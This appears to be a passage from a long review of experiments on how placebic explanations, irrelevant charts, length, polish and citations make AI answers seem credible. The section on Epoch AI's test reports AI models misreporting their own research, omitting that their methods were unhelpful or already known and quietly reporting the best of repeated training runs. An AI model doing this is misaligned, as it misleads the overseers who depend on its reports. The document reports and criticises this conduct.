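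Students who had seen boxes on the background expected significantly more mistakes on the new photographs than the other students did, although all groups had seen the classifier make mistakes at the same rates. Sensible boxes didn't make students overestimate its accuracy. But the "meaningless" boxes did give students information. A classifier that identifies a dog by the trees behind it has probably learned the wrong thing and may fail on new pictures, so students who believed the boxes had good reason to expect more mistakes. An empty sentence such as "the algorithm needs it" gives people no such reason for doubt.

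People don't always act on that kind of warning. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020), 1,058 crowd workers guessed people's ages from photographs. Most also saw a model's guess, and some saw a coloured map of the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered. The real maps highlighted the eyes and wrinkles. Faulty maps came from a second model trained to rely on background brightness. Random maps highlighted an area near the edge of the picture.

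| What people saw | Average error, in years |
|---|---|
| Only the photograph | 10.0 |
| The model's guess | 8.4 |
| The guess and a real map | 8.0 |
| The guess and a faulty map | 8.5 |
| The guess and a random map | 8.7 |

None of the maps significantly changed people's errors or how closely they followed the model, compared with seeing the guess alone, but the measurements were too imprecise to rule out a fair-sized loss of trust from the random maps. When Chu and colleagues asked whether the explanations were easy to understand and seemed reasonable, the real maps scored 5.37 out of 7, the faulty ones 5.05 and the random ones 4.71. One person noticed that the model was bad at recognising faces but said "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". Another version dropped the maps and introduced the model as "Pat", a fallible teammate with a cartoon robot face. People's average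 error in that version was 8.0 years, the same as with the real maps.

### Plausible explanations for random predictions

The experiments above mostly used explanations that were bare or visibly odd. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) made their explanations as convincing as they could. Their 162 participants predicted whether a person had a high risk of stroke, whether it would rain the next day at a place in Australia, or whether water was safe to drink. They then saw the prediction of a system called SAL3 and could change their own. SAL3's predictions were random, and the researchers selected cases so that half of them were correct.

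About half the explanations followed this pattern: SAL3 predicts a low risk of stroke because 86.36% of people with similar values also have a low risk. A program produced them by searching the data for similar cases. If fewer than 60% of those cases matched the prediction, the program used a second pattern, a list of facts with the claim that SAL3 would have predicted the opposite if those facts had been different.

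When participants had disagreed with SAL3, the explanations multiplied the odds that they would switch to its answer by 2.18. (Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a probability of 75% means odds of 3.) The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.04 to 4.56, so the true effect could be very small or quite large. The explanations also multiplied the odds of a higher rating for "I trust the system" by 2.68, with an interval from 1.36 to 5.31.

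Switching wasn't necessarily gullible, because if 86% of similar people really do have a low risk of stroke, that is a good reason to predict a low risk, regardless of how SAL3 made its prediction. The second pattern was plainly false, since SAL3 didn't use the facts at all. The experiment therefore shows that selective evidence and invented reasons can together persuade people to accept a random prediction, but it can't separate their effects.

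Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, got a stranger result with songs from the Eurovision Song Contest. Each song had come either first or last in its year, and 80 participants read the lyrics, heard a 20-second clip and guessed which. They then saw the predictions of an "AI" that was right half the time. For half the participants, each prediction came with what the team called a "bogus explanation", which sounds plausible but has nothing to do with how the system works. The researchers produced these by picking a random line of the lyrics and having ChatGPT write a justification around it.

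People who read the bogus explanations followed the AI less and were more critical of its performance, but said they trusted it more. These results call for caution, partly because only 31 of the 80 participants finished the trust questionnaire. Before seeing any explanations, the group that received them had also taken longer over their first answers and got more of them right (70% against 63%), so it may by chance have contained more careful people, who would have been harder to sway anyway. Some explanations also praised a singer's "emotive delivery", although the AI had supposedly seen only the lyrics and basic facts about each song, so an attentive reader could have caught the mistake.

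### Why the results differ

Sadeghi and colleagues propose that people rely on explanations mainly when they can't tell whether the answer is right. Anyone can see that a cat isn't a dog, so a bad explanation won't persuade them to accept a wrong label. But few people can tell from a list of chemical measurements whether water is safe, so they look for other cues. The experiments fit this idea fairly well when arranged by how easily participants could judge the answer.

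| Study | Could people judge the answer themselves? | Effect of the uninformative explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues (cats and dogs) | Easily | Lower estimates of accuracy |
| Papenmeier and colleagues (tweets) | Mostly | Lower or unchanged stated trust |
| Spillner and colleagues (Eurovision) | Partly | More stated trust, less following |
| Chu and colleagues (ages) | Partly | No significant change |
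| Lai and Tan (hotel reviews) | Hardly at all | More following |
| Sadeghi and colleagues (stroke, rain and water) | Hardly at all | More stated trust and more following |
| Eiband and colleagues (meals) | No clear right answer | More stated trust, perhaps more following |
| Ooge and colleagues (maths exercises) | No clear right answer | Unchanged stated trust, perhaps more following |

The studies differ in many other ways, so the pattern is suggestive at best. In particular, the explanations that lowered trust could look wrong, as when a red box was in the wrong place, while a sentence with no content contains nothing to disagree with. The most polished explanations in the table were also for the tasks that were hardest to check. A better experiment would keep the explanation the same and change only how easily people could check the answer.

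Stakes may matter as well, as they did at the copying machine, but these AI experiments provide little evidence about that. Lai and Tan's workers earned a two-cent bonus for each correct answer, and the Belgian students risked only an unsuitable exercise. Nobody had as much to lose as a tenant who might miss a legal deadline. Such a tenant would probably read an explanation more carefully, but that would help only if it contained something they could check.

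The evidence on expertise is even thinner. All of Eiband and colleagues' participants had IT backgrounds, yet nine out of ten said they trusted an algorithm with empty explanations. Knowing about computers may not help much if you don't know about nutrition. In Sadeghi and colleagues' experiment, people who were confident in their first answer rarely changed it, switching about 14% of the time with an explanation and 10% without. Among the least confident, the figures were 87% and 71%. That gap looks larger, but the researchers found no significant evidence that explanations affected the least confident people more.

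### Explanations written by language models

Language models can produce a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Many now write a long series of intermediate steps, called a "reasoning trace", before they answer. The trace isn't always a faithful record of how the model reached its conclusion, even though it can look like one. Users of the leading commercial models usually see a summary of the trace.

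Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such texts affect people who can follow an argument but can't easily solve the problem themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight difficult maths, physics and chemistry problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The researchers chose the problems so that four answers were right and four wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for each accurate judgement.

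There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answers. Another saw R1's full reasoning trace, and a third saw a summary. The fourth saw an argument that a different model had written afterwards, on instructions to explain why the answer was correct. The fifth saw an explanation with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (percentage points) |
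|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments lead people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, and that only two-sided explanations help them tell right from wrong. Their results support the claim about one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. But traces raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The last column, which measures how well people told the two apart, is the same for traces and two-sided explanations. Both groups judged about 60% of the answers correctly, compared with 53% for people who saw only the answers.

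The two-sided explanations seem to have made people more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike, reducing acceptance of each by about seven points compared with the traces. This is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it would for medical advice, but it doesn't mean people got better at spotting mistakes. The researchers' sample objections to a correct answer are mostly generic warnings that someone could have misapplied a rule or miscalculated. Such warnings may encourage doubt without pointing to an actual error.

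With 25 people per group, most of the differences are uncertain. One of the clearest is that the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with a one-sided written argument as with a two-sided one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.70). People who saw only the answer also had significantly lower odds of judging it properly than people who saw both sides (0.72 times as high, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.97). Traces and two-sided explanations did not differ significantly in wrong answers accepted, and the paper reports no test comparing traces or one-sided arguments with the answer alone.

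Every answer in this group came with a one-sided argument, so the presence of an argument could not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its quality still could, if wrong answers are harder to argue for convincingly than right ones. That might be why people in this group did slightly better than those who saw no explanation, even though they accepted more wrong answers.

Whether participants could check the answer mattered again. When they said they already knew the solution, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time, and no explanation improved on that. When they couldn't solve the problem, they judged the answer correctly 47% of the time with the answer alone and 59% with a trace. Explanations can therefore help people who have little else to go on, but a simple comparison with placebos would not show this.

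But people were poor judges of which explanations helped. In 83% of cases, they said a one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for traces, even though a separate model wrote the arguments after the AI had answered. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of answers and judged 56% properly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% properly. Asking users whether an explanation was helpful, as many products do with a thumbs-up button, could therefore reward the explanations that persuade people most instead of those that help them notice a wrong answer.

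## Accurate but irrelevant detail: charts, statistics and technical style

Irrelevant detail, like the tenant's chart of average rents, is true, which makes it harder to dismiss than a placebic explanation that you can reject once you notice it contains no information.

### A discriminatory model with accurate charts

Correll and colleagues tested whether accurate detail could make people trust a plainly bad model. They used records of about 20,000 people who took the US bar exam, the test for becoming a lawyer, between 1991 and 1997. Their model predicted that every Black man would fail and everyone else would pass. They based the scenario on the controversial use of algorithms to assign A-level and International Baccalaureate grades.

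The final sample was 83 online participants. Each saw eight candidates, along with the model's prediction for each one, and judged whether the candidate would pass. The screen had three versions.

| Version | People | What the screen contained |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 28 | Where the model came from, the candidate's profile and the prediction |
| Model | 27 | All of that, plus statistics about the model's accuracy |
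| Everything | 28 | All of that, plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates |

The researchers used four techniques that they consider misleading even when the data are correct. "Burying in details" means supplying so much complicated-looking data that people give up trying to follow it. For "appeals to authority", they named the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model and cited the size of the dataset and the accuracy score. The screen also called the model an "AI system", although the researchers describe it as "a glorified if statement".

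"Cherry picking" meant leaving out statistics that would have exposed the model, such as scores for how much each fact influenced its predictions. The profiles of similar candidates were also selective, giving each person's real exam result instead of the model's prediction. Showing the predictions might have revealed that every Black man got a "fail".

The last technique was "encouraging folk algorithms". A folk algorithm is a user's own theory of how a system works, and it is often wrong. The screen displayed every fact in the dataset, which suggested that the model used them all, but it used only race and gender.

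| Result | Everything | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions people agreed with | 82.6% | 69.5% (other two versions) |
| Over-reliance, as a share of errors | 89.3% | 75.3% (other two versions) |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 (other two versions) |
| Trust in the model | 25.3 | 16.8 (baseline) |

All four differences were statistically significant. The rise in agreement is about one extra prediction out of eight. Correll and colleagues don't say whether the second row counts the model's errors or the participants' own, but either way people made more mistakes by following the model when they saw the full display. People who saw the accuracy statistics without the charts had a trust score of 20.1, which did not differ significantly from the score of either other group.

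Nobody worked out the rule. Three people got part of it, for instance by naming race together with family income, while 19 comments described the model as fair. In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either group with more information. One law student who knew a lot about the bar exam argued at length that the model was unfair because test scores, grades and class rank can't capture a whole person, but the model didn't use any of those facts.

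The evidence is weaker for fairness than for trust. When participants rated the model's fairness across races from 1 to 7, the baseline group averaged 3.9 and both other groups averaged 4.8, a significant difference. Ratings of gender bias, bias in general and ethics did not differ significantly.

The groups were small, and the fullest screen added several things at once, so the experiment can't show which of them raised trust. Every participant saw the university's name, so its effect is unknown. Some of the extra detail was also relevant to the candidates. The real results of three similar people are reasonable evidence about whether someone will pass, and a participant who noticed that they matched the prediction had some reason to agree with it. That wouldn't justify more trust in the model, but it might explain part of the increase in agreement.

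### Why 93.7% accuracy was a bad score

The model's accuracy of 93.7% sounds good on its own but is lower than that of the simplest alternative, which is to predict that everyone passes. That prediction would be right about 94.8% of the time, because that is the share of candidates who passed the exam.

The gap also reveals how the model treats Black men. In a group of 20,000, passing everyone would produce about 1,040 mistakes, one for each person who failed. The discriminatory model makes about 1,260. The two differ only in their predictions for Black men, where the discriminatory model avoids a mistake for each man who failed and adds one for each man who passed:

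extra mistakes = Black men who passed − Black men who failed ≈ 1,260 − 1,040 = 220

About 220 more Black men passed than failed, and the model was wrong about most of the people it predicted would fail. Its overall score doesn't show this because the great majority of candidates belonged to other groups, and nearly all of them passed.

The same thing happens whenever one outcome is much more common than the other. A test that always comes back negative for a disease affecting one person in 1,000 is 99.9% accurate. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the score of a simple baseline, and preferably separate scores for the groups or outcomes that matter. Participants here would have learned more about the model from one added sentence, "passing everybody would score 94.8%", than they did from all the charts.

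Accuracy doesn't fit neatly into the definition of a superficial signal, because it is a real measurement of the model and often the most useful number in a document. Readers couldn't learn anything from the 93.7% figure because it had no comparison, which a developer could leave out through carelessness as easily as through dishonesty.

### Brain scans, equations and bar charts

Psychologists studied the effect of irrelevant scientific detail well before explanations of AI became common. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate explanations of psychological findings, some of which included an irrelevant statement about the brain. Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) describe that study and report two of their own in *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment*.

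One of the findings was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. The bad one restated the finding, saying that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the curse to frontal lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge, which added nothing to either explanation.

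Weisberg's team tested 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and the students, but not to the experts, who rated good explanations lower with the neuroscience than without it.

Later evidence was mixed. Scurich and Shniderman (2014) wrote in *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* that attempts to replicate the persuasive effects of irrelevant neuroscience and brain images had mostly failed. Since then, a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants has found a small but reliable effect of neuroscience information on laypeople. There is less evidence that brain images are persuasive. *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, by Farah and Hook, found little evidence that the images have undue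 influence and pointed out that the 2008 study sometimes cited for this claim didn't use brain images.

In the online study by Väth and colleagues, 430 people rated explanations from −3 to 3. Irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings given by people with little relevant education, and the effect shrank as expertise increased. But participants were not very good at judging explanations. Good ones averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, although the bad ones explained nothing. Even some experienced neuroscientists rated the bad ones highly.

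Ratings also varied about as much between the 18 topics as between good and bad explanations, so a study that uses a single example could easily mislead. In the team's classroom experiment, 887 students rated explanations of the curse of knowledge, and the good explanation scored lower with the brain talk than without it (0.28 versus 0.83, on a scale from −2 to 2). Correll and colleagues tested one model, one dataset and one set of charts, so their result needs repeating with other models, datasets and charts.

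Equations may impress people in a similar way. In an online experiment published in 2012, 200 people with postgraduate degrees read two abstracts, one in anthropology and one in sociology, and judged the quality of the research. One abstract had an extra sentence from an unrelated paper, with an equation that made no sense there. Participants tended to rate that abstract's research higher, except those with degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine.

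The best-known claim about charts, that they make a text more persuasive, has not held up. Tal and Wansink reported in 2014 that people were more likely to believe a new drug worked when a description of its trial came with a simple bar chart, which only repeated numbers already in the text. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018) ran four replications with 623 people in total and found that the chart made the text no more persuasive, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to help people understand the numbers slightly better.

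If a reader skimmed the text, a chart that repeats it can still help her, and if she becomes more confident because she now understands the numbers, she isn't being fooled. To show that a chart is decorative, researchers therefore have to measure understanding as well as trust. Correll and colleagues partly did so by asking participants to explain in their own words how the model worked.

### Experts and sceptical readers

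The studies of neuroscience and equations suggest that people resist irrelevant detail from their own field. Someone who reads equations for a living can see when one makes no sense. Expertise may not protect people in the same way from charts of AI models. Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 about tools that chart how a model uses its data. Although the tools were meant for data scientists, many of the participants trusted them too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

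A data scientist can read a histogram correctly and still be wrong about what it implies. In the bar-exam experiment, the histograms accurately showed where a candidate's scores fell, but statistical training alone wouldn't reveal that the model didn't use most of those scores. Expertise helps more when the flaw is visible in the added detail, as it was in the nonsensical equation.

More detail doesn't always raise trust. Kizilcec (2016) studied 103 students on an online course in which classmates graded one another's work and an algorithm adjusted the grades. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they saw an explanation of how the adjustment worked. That benefit disappeared when they also saw the details of their own grades. Among students who got the grade they expected, trust didn't vary with the amount of information.

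The disappointed students had a reason to look for faults, and the extra detail gave them something to argue with because it was about their own case. Participants in the bar-exam study had nothing at stake and saw detail that was mostly about other things. Scurich and Shniderman's experiments fit this explanation. People who read a newspaper article about an invented neuroscience study considered the study sound when its conclusion agreed with their beliefs, and criticised the same study when it didn't. Irrelevant detail may therefore be most effective on readers who already like the answer, and those readers are also the least likely to check it.

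### Longer explanations

Length is the simplest way to make an explanation look thorough. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier findings that people prefer longer explanations and explanations that add an empty label for what they explain. Several studies have found that length alone doesn't account for the appeal of irrelevant neuroscience, so the two effects seem at least partly separate.

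Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of length directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their main experiment, 179 people each saw 40 answers from a language model (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o) and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The questions were either multiple-choice, on subjects such as physics, or short trivia questions.

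The researchers had the models write explanations at three lengths. The long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reason, only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The explanations also varied in how sure they sounded. Each question appeared about equally often in every style, so length did not indicate whether an answer was right.

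People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short explanations, and more confident in those than in bare statements. The evidence for the first difference was strong, with the data 25 times as likely if length mattered as if it didn't (a Bayes factor of 25). The Bayes factor for the second difference was above 100.

The researchers used a score called the AUC to measure whether the extra words helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC is the probability that a participant was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. It was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the analysis favoured there being no real difference between them. Both scores are low partly because the study was designed so that an explanation was as likely to sound confident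 about a wrong answer as about a right one.

When people in a separate experiment read the models' ordinary explanations, the AUC was about 0.6. The models' probabilities for their own answers scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about when the answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations didn't convey it to readers. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers were better at spotting wrong answers, which suggests that a short statement of well-founded doubt could be more useful than a long technical explanation.

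Those models are old now, and a long explanation from a current one may contain better reasoning. That doesn't change the finding that readers responded to length even when it was uninformative. Most participants also knew little about the subjects. On the multiple-choice questions, they gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right only a third of the time.

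### What happened to good writing as a signal

Polished technical prose used to take skill and time, which gave readers some reason to respect it. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, examined what happened to that signal in science. Their data included 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, often before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They used a detection program to estimate from the words in abstracts which authors had used a language model.

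They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch reading ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer:

reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Reversing the sign turns this into a measure of complexity. They used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a rough measure of quality for preprints posted since 2023.

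More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers that people seemed to have written without AI, but with a lower chance among papers that showed signs of AI assistance. This pattern held in all three collections of preprints, which together covered physics, computer science, biology, social science and other fields. It also appeared in the scores expert reviewers gave to 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. Promotional language showed the same reversal.

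If AI had only made complex prose easier to produce, you would expect the relationship to disappear, as it did for tailored job proposals on Freelancer.com. A reversal needs further explanation. Among AI-assisted papers, complexity may indicate how much of the text the model wrote. Researchers who use a model to fix their grammar would then have simpler prose, and perhaps better research, than those who let it write everything. The study can't test this, because its detector doesn't show how an author used the model and probably misses heavily edited output. The data also end in mid-2024, and the researchers don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

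The Flesch score is also a crude measure of polish, because it would rate a clear, elegant paper with short sentences as simple. A small experiment comes closer to measuring how polish affects readers. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) gave abstracts of machine learning papers to 69 people with relevant expertise. People had written some of the abstracts, a small language model had written others from the full papers, and the same model had edited a third set.

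Of the participants, 33 had to guess which of the three kinds of abstract they were reading. They were right 35 times out of 98, about what chance would give, and recognised only three of the 33 abstracts written entirely by the model. One reader thought such an abstract was by "a well educated researcher who has a clear understanding". Among participants who knew which kind they were reading, the edited abstracts scored highest for clarity, but the differences between the three kinds were not significant. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI polish makes readers trust research more, but it does show that even specialists can no longer tell from fluent prose whether a person who understood the work wrote it.

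Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors who can no longer judge papers by their writing will rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. That would replace one shortcut with another, and it would disadvantage researchers who write in a second language, who seem to have gained most from the new tools.

### Research reports written by AI

The problem is more acute when AI systems write up experiments they have run themselves, as they now do. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better way of training a language model. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Epoch AI compared the models' methods with a recent one by human researchers that neither model had seen.

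Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Their write-ups gave a different impression, describing the methods in detail and barely acknowledging the existing work they drew on. Owen and Bye conclude that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue" but left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known or both. The detail about mechanisms had much the same effect as the histograms in the bar-exam study.

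Both models had also repeated nearly identical training runs. Results vary a little from run to run by luck, so reporting only the best one can make a useless method look like an improvement. If a method has no effect and the variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true level. Fable 5's notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and only for some measurements. Sol's write-up didn't mention them at all.

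Epoch AI's researchers found this by checking the results and reading the records of what the models had done. A reader couldn't have found it by studying the write-ups more closely. The researchers point out that needing these checks undercuts the value of handing research over to AI. One test on two models can't show how common such write-ups are, but a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, also built on a method it already knew without saying so, and it scored higher.

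### Asking authors to explain their work

For its 2027 meeting, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, requires authors to submit a video in which at least one of them explains the paper. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, AI tools have made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Such understanding is harder to fake in a video than in a written paper. STOC also limits each author to five submissions, publishes all submitted papers and no longer hides authors' names from reviewers.

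STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20 to 30 minute talk on the problem, the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the difficulties the authors overcame. The speaker must be visible. Authors may use AI to prepare their slides, but a person has to give the talk. Reviewers will ignore production quality, and a plain video call recording is fine. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper just because the talk is poor. If authors don't upload a video, the conference treats the paper as withdrawn.

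In Spence's terms, this is a sensible signal because it takes some authors much more effort than others. Someone who spent a year on a proof can talk about it for half an hour with little preparation, while someone who got it from a model last week would have to learn the material first, and would then understand at least some of it. The rule against judging production quality matters for the same reason, since authors could otherwise get a better result by buying a better camera.

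The video is still an imperfect signal, because an author can rehearse a script that a model wrote. Reviewers also can't use a recording to test whether an author can answer questions, which the committee fears these authors can't do. A live conversation would be a stronger test, but STOC's *Submissions* page lists 1,665 papers, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. The video could also disadvantage researchers who are less comfortable speaking English, even if reviewers try to judge only the substance.

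A good talk is evidence that the author understands the work, but an author can understand a flawed proof and explain it well. STOC accounts for this by requiring every claim and proof to be in the paper and barring authors from using the video to fix mistakes or fill gaps. Authors will hear the committee's decisions in February 2027, so it's too early to tell whether the videos help reviewers or whether authors just get better at making them.

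## Citations that readers count but seldom check

If the reference under an AI answer leads to the law that sets the tenant's notice period, she can use it to check the answer. The reference can also show where the answer came from, if the system read the cited page before writing. Even if she never opens it, the reference can make the answer seem more authoritative.

A citation can help a reader check whether an AI system's answer is wrong and understand why the system gave it. Both uses require a source that supports the claim. Even a supporting source may have played no part in producing the answer, since a system can generate the answer first and then search for pages that match it. A citation that only lends authority is a superficial credibility signal, and the papers that developers link in model cards can work the same way.

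### Citations picked at random

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports a March 2024 experiment on whether people trust an answer more when it has citations, and whether the citations need to be relevant. Each of the 303 online participants typed in ten questions of their own and read ChatGPT's answers, which were cut to at most three sentences. Depending on the participant's group, an answer had zero, one or five citations, shown as numbers in brackets. Some participants got citations to relevant web pages, while others got citations to pages picked at random from those found for earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

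| Citations per answer | Average trust | People who inspected at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.73 | – |
| One | 8.10 | 24 of 96 |
| Five | 8.17 | 59 of 101 |

Answers with citations scored significantly higher than answers without, but five citations did no better than one. People inspected the sources of only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10%. That figure overstates how often people checked sources, because it counts anyone who moved the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address. They didn't have to read the page, and a cursor can cross a number by accident, especially when there are five of them.

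The "valid" citations in this experiment couldn't show where an answer came from, because ChatGPT wrote the answer first and the researchers then put it into Google and cited the top results. "Valid" therefore means that the page ranked highly in a Google search for the answer, which doesn't necessarily mean that the page supports it.

According to the abstract, citations raised trust even when they were random, but random citations scored significantly below valid ones. Compared with no citations, valid ones raised trust by 0.394 points and random ones by only 0.126 (0.394 − 0.268). The published group sizes and spreads imply a standard error of roughly 0.11 for the 0.126 figure, so the benefit of random citations could easily be due to chance.

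It is also unclear why answers with random citations scored lower than answers with valid ones. The citations looked the same until someone moved the mouse over them, which people did for only a tenth of the answers. For those answers alone to lower the average by 0.27, they would have had to lose nearly three points each on average. But answers with random citations that people had inspected still averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Finding one bad citation might also have made people doubt later answers, but Ding and colleagues looked for such a drop and found no significant one.

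Part of the gap may reflect who ended up in which group. Each person gave ten ratings, and the analysis treated all 3,040 ratings as independent, which makes chance differences between groups of people look more reliable than they are. The overall effect of having citations is larger and would probably remain in a stricter analysis.

People who inspected citations also trusted the answers less. The researchers had predicted this from the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust, in which trusting someone means not monitoring them. On this view, a citation raises trust by making it possible to check, and people who do check show that they have doubts. But participants chose when to look, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they looked because they already had doubts or started to doubt because of what they saw. To find out, a researcher would have to tell randomly selected people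 to open the sources.

### One bad link among good ones

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a much larger experiment in spring 2024, with 4,927 people who matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everybody read answers from Google's AI search feature to the same nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The researchers varied what appeared around the text. Participants rated each answer's accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a trust score from 1 to 7.

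| What people saw with the AI answer | Change in trust compared with the answer alone |
|---|---|
| Clickable references | +0.09 |
| An explanation of how AI search works | −0.01 |
| Colours marking which statements had support online | −0.16 |
| The share of users who had found such answers helpful | +0.02 |

Only the changes for references and colours were statistically significant. References also made people more willing to share an answer with a friend. The effect on trust was small, less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale, and varied by topic. References significantly raised trust in answers about inflation, jobs replaced by AI and civilian oversight of police, but had no significant effect for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. People may already have firm views on some of those subjects, but that doesn't obviously explain the result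 for taxes.

Li and Aral tested whether the quality of references mattered by making a second version of seven answers with one reference replaced in each. Five got a broken link, and two got a working link to an irrelevant page. Each person in the references group saw altered versions of some answers and the originals of others. The bad link lowered trust by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the measurement was precise enough to rule out a drop of more than about 0.05.

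The researchers conclude that references raise trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". That goes somewhat further than the experiment supports, because the other links in each answer were left unchanged, and a reader who clicked on a good one would have had no reason to suspect the rest. The evidence on links to irrelevant pages is also much weaker than the evidence on broken links. Only two answers had such links, so the data can't rule out a loss of trust larger than the whole benefit of having references.

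Two of Google's nine answers misused their sources even before the researchers changed anything. The answer about government policy to fight inflation included advice for fighting deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The answer about vaccines limited a booster recommendation to ages 19 to 26, but the article it cited gave a much wider range. Nine answers from January 2024 are too few to show how often AI search made such mistakes then, let alone now. But inflation was one of the three topics on which references raised trust, and readers could have seen the mistake in the cited article's title.

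People did pay some attention to the references. They spent about six seconds longer on each answer that had references and clicked slightly more often on the page, mostly during the first few tasks. But people whose first answer contained a bad link trusted that answer no less than others did, so the extra effort doesn't seem to have helped them find the problem.

The explanation was a general text based on Google's description of AI search, with a list of pros and cons. Like a placebic explanation, it contained nothing about the particular answer. On average it made no difference, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI, perhaps because the information was new only to them.

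The colours gave readers the most information about the answers. Green marked statements that had support online, and orange marked statements with conflicting evidence or none. Trust fell when people saw both colours, and further when they saw only orange. Yet trust rose when readers were given a list of links, which they had to check themselves.

### What the public votes for and what researchers vote for

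Both experiments asked people to rate one answer at a time. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) instead asked people which of two answers to the same question they preferred. On a public website, anyone could put a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and vote for the better answer. The site collected more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks.

They analysed the votes with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every AI system a strength score and predicts each vote from the difference in scores. They then added features of the answers, such as the number of citations:

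log odds that A beats B = strength of A − strength of B + β × (citations in A − citations in B)

The coefficient β measures how strongly votes go with the difference in citations between two answers, after that difference is put on a standard scale. It was 0.209, so if two systems are otherwise equal, a difference of one unit gives the answer with more citations about a 55% chance of winning, instead of 50%.

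For about 800 conversations, the team also used a language model to split the answers into claims and judge whether each cited page supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, both equivalent to about a 57% chance of winning. Voters therefore seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

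These are correlations, and answers with many citations may have been better in ways the analysis missed. Some of the "irrelevant" citations were close to the subject, for example when an answer went subtly beyond its source, which only a careful reader would notice. Votes can also reflect things other than accuracy, since a user might reasonably prefer the answer with more links because she wants something to read next.

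*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar contest for questions about scientific literature and got a different result. It started with 102 researchers, each with at least two peer-reviewed publications and an hour of training, and analysed 20,832 votes.

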